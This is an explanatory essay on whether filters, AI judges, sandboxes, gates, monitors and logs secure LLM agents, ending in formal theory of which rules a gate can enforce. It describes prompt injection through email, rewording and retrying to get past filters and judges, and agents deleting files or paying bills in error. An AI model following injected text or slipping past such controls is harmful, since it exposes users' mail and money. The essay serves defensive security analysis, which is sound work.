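# Do monitoring, logging and policing make non-deterministic LLM programs secure?

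## What are these measures, and why do some call them security theatre?

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model of text. Given a passage, it generates a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM program is software whose behaviour depends partly on an LLM's output. Developers have connected these programs to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and command lines. A program that uses such tools over many steps is called an agent. LLM programs are non-deterministic, meaning they can behave differently on identical input.

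For that reason, and because outsiders try to manipulate LLM programs, operators add further controls. Some screen text or block actions, some confine the program, and others raise alerts or keep records. Some engineers and security writers call many of these controls "security theatre". Their opponents reply that all security consists of imperfect layers.

### One request, from prompt to payment

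Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, send messages and pay bills, and the user asks it to pay the electricity bill that came this week. The model has no connection to the mailbox or the bank. A harness, which is ordinary software, passes text to the model and carries out its requests. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one text. From this text, the model generates a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for electricity bills. The harness runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the text. From the longer text, the model generates another tool call with a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness submits this to the bank with the user's credentials, and the bank transfers the money. The model then generates a reply reporting the payment, and the run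 ends because the reply contains no tool call.

Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, describes the same cycle in pi, the programming agent he wrote. The loop has no step limit and runs until the model stops making tool calls. A control can act at only four places in this cycle: the text that enters or leaves the model, a tool call before the harness executes it, the environment in which the call takes effect, and the record of the run.

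### Attack and accident

Much of the text that the assistant works from comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an outsider's instructions, and email is an easy way to deliver it. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term in 2022, gives the example of a friendly message asking someone's assistant to forward his password-reset emails to another address (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model in one stream of tokens. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier with Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi, traces the flaw to the architecture, which has no boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Older software had a similar flaw that let attackers run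 database commands by typing them into a web form, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers fixed it with queries that make the database treat anything typed into the form as data. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs will ever have an equivalent fix, since inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that outsiders can talk into using its powers on their behalf. In the worst case, an attacker could then do anything with the user's mailbox and money that the assistant's tools allow.

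The assistant can also do harm without an attacker. It might misread the task, taking a payment reminder for a second bill and paying twice, or exceed the task, paying a bill when the user asked only whether one had arrived. Programming agents have caused harm this way in many real cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports, across 13 agent frameworks, of agents misusing the filesystem by corrupting data, deleting files or leaking secrets. Public reports can establish that such misuse happens, but not how often per task. In August 2026, Willison also distinguished agents that accidentally delete the wrong files or clear a live database from agents that follow smuggled instructions, and he worries more about the latter.

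The distinction between attacks and accidents matters for every control. A filter that looks for an attacker's instructions won't catch the assistant paying the wrong bill by its own mistake. Unlike an accident, an attack can involve a deliberate search for gaps in a control.

### The measures, placed on the assistant

| Measure | On the email assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A classifier screens incoming emails for injected instructions and outgoing messages for passwords or account numbers | Prevents, if it recognises the text |
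| Rule-based gate | Ordinary code blocks any payment above a set amount or to a payee outside a fixed list | Prevents what the rule forbids |
| AI judge | Another model rates each proposed payment or message, and the harness drops those it rates harmful or unauthorised | Prevents, if the rating is right |
| Sandbox | The program runs in isolation and can reach only the mail server and one account with a small balance | Limits the damage |
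| Approval prompt | The harness shows the payment to the user and waits for a click | Prevents, if the user notices the fault |
| Monitor | A separate system tracks the run and raises an alert at, say, twenty payments in a minute | Detects |
| Log | The harness stores the text, tool calls and results of each run | Records |

A monitor prevents further harm only if a person or another program stops the run in time. A log helps with investigation and repair afterwards. *AI Guardrails Demystified*, a practitioner's guide to securing AI applications, separates controls on what a model should do from controls on what it can do. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a "should" control, while a sandbox or narrow permissions are "can" controls, which still hold when the model produces a bad plan.

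Controls on what the program can do also make it less useful. David C relays a simple rule: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant loses its payment tool as soon as it opens a stranger's email. This blocks the injected instruction, but it also blocks the request to pay the electricity bill, because the bill is itself an email from outside. The user would have to confirm the payee by some other route. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, makes a similar tradeoff. It restricts outgoing network requests so that stolen data has fewer ways out, but an injected instruction can still distort an answer. Willison approved of it because the restriction doesn't depend on an AI system's decision.

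In August 2026, by contrast, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans in its programming agent Claude Code. In this mode, an AI judge handles most approvals in place of the user.

The word "guardrail" comes up often in this argument, but writers use it to mean different things. *AI Guardrails Demystified* uses it for every measure in the table and for company policy. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-injection contest HackAPrompt, uses it for models that classify the main model's inputs and outputs (Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*). A claim such as "guardrails don't work" is therefore narrower than it sounds when Schulhoff makes it.

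### Schneier's term

The phrase "security theatre" comes from Schneier's writing on physical security. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines it as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His example was a hospital that fitted newborns with radio tags to prevent abduction. By his figures the chance of abduction was about 1 in 375,000, so the tags did little for safety, but they calmed parents whose fear far exceeded the danger. Schneier approved of the tags because he saw security as both a reality and a feeling, and thought theatre can be useful when it brings an exaggerated fear closer to the facts. He thought it harmful when it makes people feel safer than they are, and complained that politicians and corporations usually use it that way, as a substitute for the hard work of improving security.

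Two years later, in *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) used stricter wording, describing measures that make people feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples were guards who check photo identification in office lobbies and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He also objected to measures designed around the last attack, such as confiscating liquids, because terrorists can evade them with a small change of tactics.

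A filter that stops half of all attacks is not theatre under the 2009 definition, because it improves security. It might still be theatre under the 2007 definition if its maker built it chiefly to reassure people. Under either definition, calling a measure theatre means claiming that it does little and that people feel safer because of it. Evidence that a filter misses attacks supports the first claim but doesn't show whether people feel safer.

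### Who makes the charge

Zechner calls the security measures in other programming agents "mostly security theater". His own agent, pi, is an open-source rival with no permission prompts and no model that checks commands before they run. He tells uneasy users to put it in a container, a form of sandbox. Pelaseyed (2026), a co-founder of the agent-security company Superagent, applies the phrase to "most AI guardrails on the market today" in *AI Guardrails Are Useless*, but he accepts guardrails that fit the particular agent. Ewing (2026), in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, calls guardrails "the TSA of AI", after the agency that screens passengers at American airports. He built Exogram, a rule-based gate that competes with the products he criticises. *Permission Fatigue Is Not a UX Problem. It Is a Security Failure*, by grith, which sells a security proxy for programming agents, criticises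 approval prompts in the same way. Schulhoff, who sells courses, security advice and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), uses a cruder word than "theatre".

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the only academic work in the group, criticises red-teaming itself. It examines six industry exercises and 104 research papers and finds no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what its results should lead to. None of the six exercises ended in a decision to withhold the model. The paper concludes that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". This criticism concerns tests rather than live controls, and the paper acknowledges that all six exercises turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

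Several of these critics have a commercial reason to describe competing controls as worse than useless when "weaker than advertised" might be more accurate, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Five claims under one name

The broadest claim is that nobody can secure a program whose behaviour is unpredictable. Willison asks how sure a developer can be that a model told to ignore commands found in emails will do so on every run, even if it does on most. The security organisation OWASP, quoted in LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, doubts that foolproof prevention exists "given the stochastic influence at the heart of the way models work". Agentic Software Engineering's *Guardrails* dismisses filters as "inadequate" because they operate within "a large, non-deterministic system". Ewing agrees that models are unpredictable but thinks this discredits only controls that are also unpredictable.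 He would leave the model as it is and put a fixed list of permitted actions between it and the bank.

Critics therefore complain that one model guards another with the same weakness. An AI judge is a language model, and so are many filters. Ewing calls this "asking a guessing system to evaluate whether another guessing system guessed correctly". If the judge reads the same email to rate the assistant's payment, the text that misled the assistant may mislead the judge too. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted, add that separate models "double the attack surface", because an attacker can target either. The strength of the claim depends on how often two models fail on the same case, which none of these writers measures.

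Schulhoff mainly argues that vendors' tests don't account for attackers who adapt. Vendors, he writes, usually test a filter on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to defeat other systems, so it naturally scores well. An adaptive attacker studies the filter and changes the attack until it passes. In live contests on his platform, filters slowed participants somewhat but didn't deter them. David C similarly notes that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways to get past filters that block known bad phrases, and Pelaseyed complains of products that are updated every quarter while new techniques appear every week. Willison therefore treats a vendor's claim to catch 95% of attacks as a failing grade. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, goes further: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He wrote this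 after a researcher showed that a document shared with a ChatGPT user could cause the program to leak access keys from the user's files. These arguments concern deliberate attacks and have little bearing on accidental errors, such as paying a bill twice.

Some harmful actions never reach a control, and others reach it as a series of steps that each look harmless. Zechner argues that once an agent can write and run code "it's pretty much game over", because the code can find routes to data and the network that nobody thought to guard. He concedes that cutting off the network would stop data from leaking, but says it would also make the agent "mostly useless". Ewing worries about combinations of permitted actions. If the email assistant is allowed to read the address book and send messages, a gate that inspects one tool call at a time could approve both steps and let the assistant send the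 address book to an outsider. Pelaseyed reports that his company has red-teamed more than 50 agents and that the faults lay mostly in how each agent combined its tools and data, where off-the-shelf products rarely catch them. He publishes no breakdown of those cases.

The remaining claim, that the display creates false confidence, is closest to what Schneier meant. Schulhoff warns that guardrails "likely make you overconfident in your security posture", and Pelaseyed calls them "a false sense of security dressed up as a product". Feffer and colleagues, who also analysed public comments to a US standards agency, argue that talk of red-teaming does more to "assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to solve the problem. grith compares approval prompts with cookie banners and Windows permission dialogs, which people learned to click through. The critics state this claim more strongly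 than their evidence supports. Schulhoff calls his account of how a worried security chief comes to buy a guardrail "somewhat speculative", and none of the critics surveyed buyers to find out what they believe they have bought.

### The reply from defence in depth

Defenders of layered controls accept most of the critics' premises but not their conclusion. They argue for defence in depth, which means arranging several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, co-written by the inventor of the term "security theatre", accepts that nobody can fix prompt injection in current models, but treats it as the first step in an attack of up to seven steps, any of which a defender can interrupt. To steal money through the email assistant, a thief must, in a single run, get a message past the filter and produce a payment that the gate permits, to a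 listed payee and under the limit, before a monitor or the user notices. *AI Guardrails Demystified* describes a customer-support agent that opens a web page containing hidden instructions and starts to collect other customers' records. A restricted connection could have kept the page out, and a tool that returns one record at a time would have made the bulk collection impossible. Without either, a scan of outgoing text could still have caught the names, and a kill switch could have ended the run. Attackers' failed attempts also leave traces, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. The same controls work against accidents, where no opponent is looking for gaps. A payment limit, for example, caps the loss from a misread bill as well as from a theft. To avoid false confidence, defenders recommend stating the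 risk that remains. David C tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adds that an LLM may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

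## Does non-deterministic behaviour by itself make a program impossible to secure?

Operators can secure a program without being able to predict its behaviour, contrary to the critics' broadest claim. For decades they have run unpredictable and even hostile programs, and limited the harm by restricting what those programs can reach. Non-determinism does make it harder to learn from tests how a program will behave, and how much harder depends partly on where the variation comes from.

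### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of non-determinism is deliberate random sampling. At each step, an LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

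*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An LLM's calculations contain many long sums in which this can happen.

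The lab traced the variation to the way servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is chosen, and all the later text follows from that token. Many engineers had blamed the parallel cores of graphics chips, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on such a chip gives results that match to the last bit.

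To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The change also made generation slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with a better routine for one step. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the lab's work, for SGLang, a program for serving models. Operators who run their own models can therefore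 have repeatable output if they accept slower answers.

This fix covers one model on one combination of hardware and software. A provider can also replace the model behind a name that its customers keep using. Developers can guard against this by requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used an undated name to have GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 test questions in May and August. About 19% of the outcomes changed, and Yorke warned that a change of model might account for some of the differences. But 21% changed between runs of a dated version on a single day, so the figures show no sign of an update, though a customer using an undated name can't rule one out.

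An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. If a user twice asks the email assistant to find the electricity bill, a new message may arrive between the two requests, or an outsider may add instructions to a web page that the assistant opens. Even a deterministic program may then respond differently to the same typed request, because the rest of its input has changed, and fixing the arithmetic would not prevent this.

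Small differences also grow over a long run, because the result of each tool call affects the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an agent reaches the same outcome on repeated attempts and whether it takes similar steps. The email assistant might pay the right bill every time but open one email on Monday and forty on Tuesday, which would expose it to far more text from strangers on Tuesday.

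### Deterministic, predictable and robust

A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if someone can tell in advance what it will do. It is robust to hostile input if no input from an outsider can make it do something forbidden. A program can have any of these properties without the others, though the argument over LLM programs often treats them as one. Software that generates encryption keys has to be non-deterministic, because it is secure only if outsiders can't guess the keys. The web forms that were vulnerable to SQL injection ran on deterministic software, and the same malicious entry worked every time.

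A deterministic LLM would have the same problem. Suppose the email assistant ran on a single model version with the lab's fix, and a thief found a message that caused it to forward password-reset emails. It would forward them every time it processed that message in the same context. A thief with a copy of the model could test messages in private and send only the one that worked. Fixed outputs would prevent the thief from succeeding by resending a failed message in the same context, but the thief could still reword the message, which would make it a new input.

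AI judges can also be repeatable without being robust. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a record of an agent's behaviour and a written policy, and asked whether the behaviour was safe or unsafe. They ran each identical prompt three times at temperature 0, then reworded the policy. Three human annotators checked that the rewording kept its meaning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave different verdicts in only 1.1% of pairs of identical runs, but the rewording changed a further 7.6% of its verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of pairs, but rewording added only 1.1 percentage points, which could have been chance. The more repeatable judge was more sensitive to rewording, even though the rewording wasn't designed to change its verdicts.

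### Confining a program that nobody can predict

Computer security faced this problem long before LLMs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel advising the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some users would write their own programs, and any user might be hostile. Nobody could know beforehand what those programs would do, so the panel wanted proof that a malicious user could not take control of the system or reach unauthorised data.

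This work produced a design called the reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, defines it as a trusted component that a program cannot bypass and that stops any security-relevant action that breaks a policy. In the email assistant, the rule-based gate on payments can serve as a reference monitor. It needs no information about why the model generated a payment call. If the gate's limit is $200, the chance of a $500 payment is zero, however often the model proposes one. Even an attacker with complete control of the model would face the same limit.

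That guarantee holds only if the gate's code is correct, the program can't alter the gate and every payment passes through it. It also covers only what a rule can express. Checking whether a message contains personal information may require an AI judge, which would make the result uncertain again.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue that cautious companies should ask whether they can rule out certain actions, even under attack, instead of asking how an agent usually behaves. When they replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 on a test of customer-service agents, the share of runs that broke a security or safety rule fell from 52% to 20%. A better model can lower that share further, but it can't guarantee that an agent will never take the actions a company wants to rule out.

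Operating systems and browsers work on the same principle as the gate. A browser runs scripts from websites its user has never visited, without first working out what the scripts will do, but it restricts the files, memory and devices they can reach. *ActPlane* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents by enforcing their rules inside the operating system. The aim is for the rules to hold despite model errors or prompt injection.

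Operating systems in 1972 already had some protection against buggy programs, but almost none of them could withstand a deliberate attack, as Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. Anderson's panel also thought that engineers had little chance of securing a finished system by adding controls afterwards. By that standard, a gate that is the assistant's only route to the bank is much better than a filter added to an assistant with unrestricted access.

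### The comparison with employees

Companies also get useful work from people whose behaviour they can't predict. A clerk may misread a bill, take a bribe or fall for a fraudulent email, so the employer sets a spending limit, requires a second signature on large payments and gives the clerk access only to the accounts needed for the job. None of these measures depends on the clerk behaving the same way every day, and all of them would work on the email assistant.

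But employers also rely on consequences. Most clerks know that if they steal, they may lose their job, have to repay the money or go to prison. A model has no job or money to lose, and its operator can't sue it. A threat of punishment in the prompt might change the model's output, but an outsider's instructions could override it like any other text there. The law can deter only the people and companies around the model. Hong and colleagues point out that when an agent acts for a company, the risk falls mainly on the operator. A company that expects to pay for mistakes has a good reason to lower the payment limit, but its liability doesn't stop the model from making another bad tool call.

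An attack on a model can also reach more targets than a fraud against a human clerk. A fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious or have been warned, whereas a message that fools one copy of a model may work on other copies at many companies on the same day. The fraudster may also be able to rehearse on the same model beforehand, which is difficult to do with a clerk.

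The comparison therefore supports putting hard limits on the assistant, but not giving it as much freedom as a trusted clerk. A company can give the clerk some of that freedom because the clerk can be dismissed and prosecuted. Those threats don't apply to the assistant, so it should have tighter limits when doing the same job.

### What a clean test proves

The main problem with non-determinism is that it makes testing less reliable. A deterministic program that handles an email correctly once will do so again in the same context until someone changes the program, whereas one success from a non-deterministic program shows only that it can handle the email correctly. Suppose the assistant leaks a password on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A single test would miss the fault 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

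Testers can run more trials, but the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose 300 independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, *n* failure-free trials support an upper bound of about 3/*n* at that confidence level. Showing that failures occur less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 failure-free trials. An assistant that processes 1,000 emails a day could pass the 300-trial test and still fail nearly ten times a day.

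Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of failure, independent of the others. For accidents this can be a fair approximation if the tester picks test emails at random from the kind the assistant will receive. But if 1% of emails cause a failure every time and the rest never do, running one randomly chosen email 100 times gives only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, not 63%.

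The assumption fails altogether against an adaptive attacker. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the assistant fails on email *x*. Tests on ordinary mail estimate the average of *p*(*x*) over that mail, but the attacker looks for the email with the highest *p*(*x*) and uses each unsuccessful attempt to choose the next one. The average could be well under 1% even if the assistant fails nine times in ten on one particular email, so 300 trials on ordinary mail without a failure put no limit on the attacker's chance of success.

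The 63% figure can be too low or too high. An attacker who has rehearsed may succeed on the first attempt, while 100 attempts to get a $500 payment past a working $200 limit will all fail. Making the model deterministic wouldn't fix the test, because in a fixed context *p*(*x*) would be either 0 or 1 for each email, and the tester would still have to find the emails for which it is 1.

Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", the red teams of the time. Their results depended heavily on their skill. If a team got in, it had found a flaw, but if it failed, all anyone could say was that "the security state of the system is unknown". No team that the panel knew of had failed.

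Adding a gate can make earlier test results less useful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that when a gate relies on fallible judgements about meaning, runs without the gate may not be enough to predict how the program will perform with it. One likely reason is that a block changes what the program does next. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents treat a blocked action as feedback and try another. This is useful when the second action is safe, but the earlier tests may never have included that action.

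### How often verdicts change on a repeat

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of how refusals change between runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Across the five runs at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%.

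Some of these changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers. Many others were switches between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted hedged answers as refusals, the average share of requests with a change fell from 25% to 11%. The largest model tested had only 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models behind commercial agents.

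An attacker can exploit this randomness simply by asking again. Larsen looked at the 454 pairs of request and model in which the model complied at least once, about 13% of the total. For half of them, the expected number of tries before the model complied was two or fewer. The calculation leaves out every request that a model never fully complied with, so it doesn't give the success rate for harmful requests in general.

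AI judges on agent-safety cases were somewhat steadier. Weng and colleagues reran five of them at temperature 0, and the share of pairs of identical runs that disagreed ranged from 0.7% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, was 6.3%, so size alone doesn't prevent disagreement. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which human labels differed, which probably makes these rates higher than in ordinary use.

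Outside safety, the results vary more widely. In Yorke's same-day runs, which also used temperature 0, 21% of outcomes changed on a rerun even though the overall score moved by only about one point. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each question and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. But Yagubyan had chosen pairs of answers close in quality. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 was far more consistent when judging whether agents had admitted to leaving work incomplete. Over eight runs on each of 774 cases, 91% got the same verdict every time, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

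Much of this spread is probably due to how many close calls each test contained. In Yorke's data, 43% of outcomes changed where the judge had rated the two answers equal, but only about 5% where it had a strong preference. If safety judges behave similarly, a plainly wrong payment will usually get the same verdict on every run, which helps against accidental errors. But an attacker can aim for borderline cases and keep trying. If a judge rejects a payment 94 times in 100, and the harness lets the agent submit it 20 times with an independent verdict each time, the chance that at least one attempt passes is about 71%.

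The harness can close this gap by storing the first rejection and applying it to any identical request. An operator can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, which is a lot of extra computing for every payment. Voting also removes only random error. If an injected email misleads the judge on most runs, a majority of 11 will be wrong more often than a single run.

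## What can a fixed rule guarantee?

A $200 payment limit is easy to enforce because ordinary code only has to compare two numbers. Operators also want rules that are harder to put into code, such as "never reveal anything personal" or "make sure every payment gets confirmed". Computer scientists have worked out which rules a gate can enforce without fail. Whether a rule is enforceable in this way depends on its form, regardless of the model behind the gate.

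### Violations that show at a definite point

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program's actions and can stop the program, but can do nothing else. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can undo it.

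"Never pay more than $200 at once" is a safety property, because a run that breaks it does so at a particular payment. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because a payment that has gone unconfirmed for a week may still be confirmed tomorrow, so there is no moment at which the program has definitely broken the rule.

To state this exactly, treat a run as an endless sequence of actions *x*, and a policy *P* as the set of all sequences that comply with it. *P* is a safety property if every *x* outside *P* has some first *n* actions that no continuation *y* can rescue:

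*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *n* such that, for every *y*, *x*₁…*x*ₙ*y* ∉ *P*

Those first *n* actions form a "bad prefix". To enforce the policy, a gate has to stop the run from ever completing one.

Schneider was writing about ordinary programs. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University describes four ways AI agents make the older theory harder to apply. Some rules for agents depend on judgements about meaning, many of the agents' actions are irreversible, their actions can involve an unlimited variety of names and amounts, and outsiders can influence what the agents propose.

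### Ray's theorem

Ray models a gate that receives each proposed action before it takes effect, along with the history of actions already gone through. A useful gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the model proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a run that would have complied anyway. Both conditions are needed because a gate could meet the first by blocking everything or the second by allowing everything.

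According to Ray's first theorem, a gate can meet both conditions exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's rule language can tell violation-free histories from the rest. In symbols, for any policy *P* that at least one run can satisfy:

*P* is enforceable by a (*T*; Π)-gate ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π]

Good(*P*) is the set of finite histories that contain no violation. *T* is the set of tests that the rule language allows, such as comparing an amount with a fixed number. Π is a list of yes-or-no facts that the gate receives from outside, such as whether a message contains personal data. A register automaton is a simple machine with a fixed set of states and some memory for names and running totals. RA[*T*; Π] is everything that a register automaton can recognise using the tests in *T* and the facts in Π.

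Half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would move the automaton into a violation. It is sound because a run can break a safety property only by completing a bad prefix. A compliant run never triggers a block.

The other half shows why a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy isn't a safety property, some forbidden run could still become compliant after any finite number of steps. A transparent gate must therefore allow each action in that run. It ends up allowing the whole forbidden run, so it isn't sound. Ray adds that random choices inside the gate wouldn't let it enforce more policies.

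The model enters this theorem only as a source of proposals, and the result covers every possible stream of them.

### Three rules for the email assistant

Ray's own example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

- It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a cap within a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

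The revocation rule needs one bit of memory. The gate sets a flag when the user revokes access, and from then on it blocks every message.

The daily cap needs a running total for each recipient and each day. When the model proposes a transfer of *v* dollars, the gate looks up what the recipient has already received that day and allows the transfer only if spent + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap. Suppose the cap is $200 and the assistant proposes four payments on Monday:

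| Proposed payment | Recipient's total so far | Test | Result | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 to the electricity company | $0 | 0 + 120 = 120 ≤ 200 | Allowed | $120 |
| $90 to the electricity company | $120 | 120 + 90 = 210 > 200 | Blocked | $120 |
| $90 to the plumber | $0 | 0 + 90 = 90 ≤ 200 | Allowed | $90 |
| $80 to the electricity company | $120 | 120 + 80 = 200 ≤ 200 | Allowed | $200 |

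The blocked payment leaves the total at $120 because no money moved, so the later $80 still fits. After that, the electricity company can't receive another dollar until Tuesday, when the gate starts a new total. The date must come from a clock that the model can't alter. The gate must also reject negative amounts, or a "payment" of −$100 would make room for another $100.

An injected email, a misread bill or an unlucky random sample can change what the model proposes, but not the flag or the running total. As long as the gate works and nothing bypasses it, an operator can promise that both rules will hold, even without testing the model.

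The personal-data rule also has the right form, since the violation happens at a definite moment, when the message is sent. The gate can check the recipient against the approved list exactly, but it must also determine whether the message contains personal data, and there is no exact test for that. "The new hire in accounts is pregnant" contains no name, number or address, yet most of the office could work out who it means. Ray's theorem takes the classification of each message as given. If the classification is always right, the gate enforces the rule perfectly. In practice an AI judge has to classify the messages, so the operator can promise only that no message the judge labels personal will go to an unapproved recipient. Ray handles the judge's mistakes with separate, statistical results.

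An operator who wants a firm guarantee can use a blunter rule that blocks all email to anyone outside the list. This rule requires no judgement about content and prevents every leak by email to those people, but it also prevents the assistant from answering their harmless questions.

### Promises about the future, and rule sets nobody can check

Ray gives "every payment is eventually confirmed" as an example of a rule that a gate cannot enforce. The gate must allow or block a payment as soon as the model proposes it. If it blocks the payment, it may have ruined a run in which the confirmation was about to follow. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. Some older enforcement mechanisms could handle this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate cannot delay an action.

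Adding a deadline would make a violation detectable at a definite time, but a gate can't prevent the deadline from passing, and by then it is too late to stop the payment. The practical solution is to require confirmation before each payment instead of after it. That is a safety property, which a gate can enforce with one flag per payment.

There is also a limit on checking rules before anyone relies on them. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, no procedure can decide for every rule set in that language whether it ever forbids anything. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so Ray constructs a rule set that simulates a program one step at a time and reaches a violation only if the program halts. A procedure that could decide whether any such rule set ever forbids anything could therefore decide whether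 any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s.

The gate would still work, since it can compute its verdict at each step. But the operator would lose a dependable automatic check for badly written rules that never apply to anything. An operator might believe for months that a cap was in force when a coding error meant it never applied.

Ordinary spending caps, quotas and revocation rules avoid this problem. Their totals only go up, and the gate compares each total with a fixed number. Once a total passes $200, its exact value no longer matters, so a checker working in whole dollars needs only 202 cases: each value from 0 to 200, and "more than 200". Since every recipient has the same cap, checking one imaginary recipient covers them all. Operators therefore have a reason to prefer a simple rule language to a powerful one.

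### How many real requirements fit

The theorem is useful only if enough of the rules operators care about have this form. Hong and colleagues counted such rules in three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. These cover airline customer service (τ²-Bench), a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) and an assistant for medical records (MedAgentBench). MedAgentBench had no security rules, so the researchers had language models write some. After the researchers set aside sentences that weren't really rules for the agent, 126 requirements remained.

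Ordinary code could enforce 93 of these, or 74%. The share was highest for the car assistant (17 of 18), followed by the airline (42 of 51), and lowest for medical records (34 of 57). Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. Five, all medical, needed the gate to track the order of actions or the origin of information.

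The remaining requirements included keeping a neutral tone, making no unsupported statements and using common sense. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can check whether the customer's message contains the word "compensation", but it can't reliably determine whether the customer is asking for it.

The researchers then ran the agents with and without gates. They counted only violations of the rules that their gates covered, so with a gate the figure is zero by design:

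| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no gate | Tasks completed, no gate | Tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
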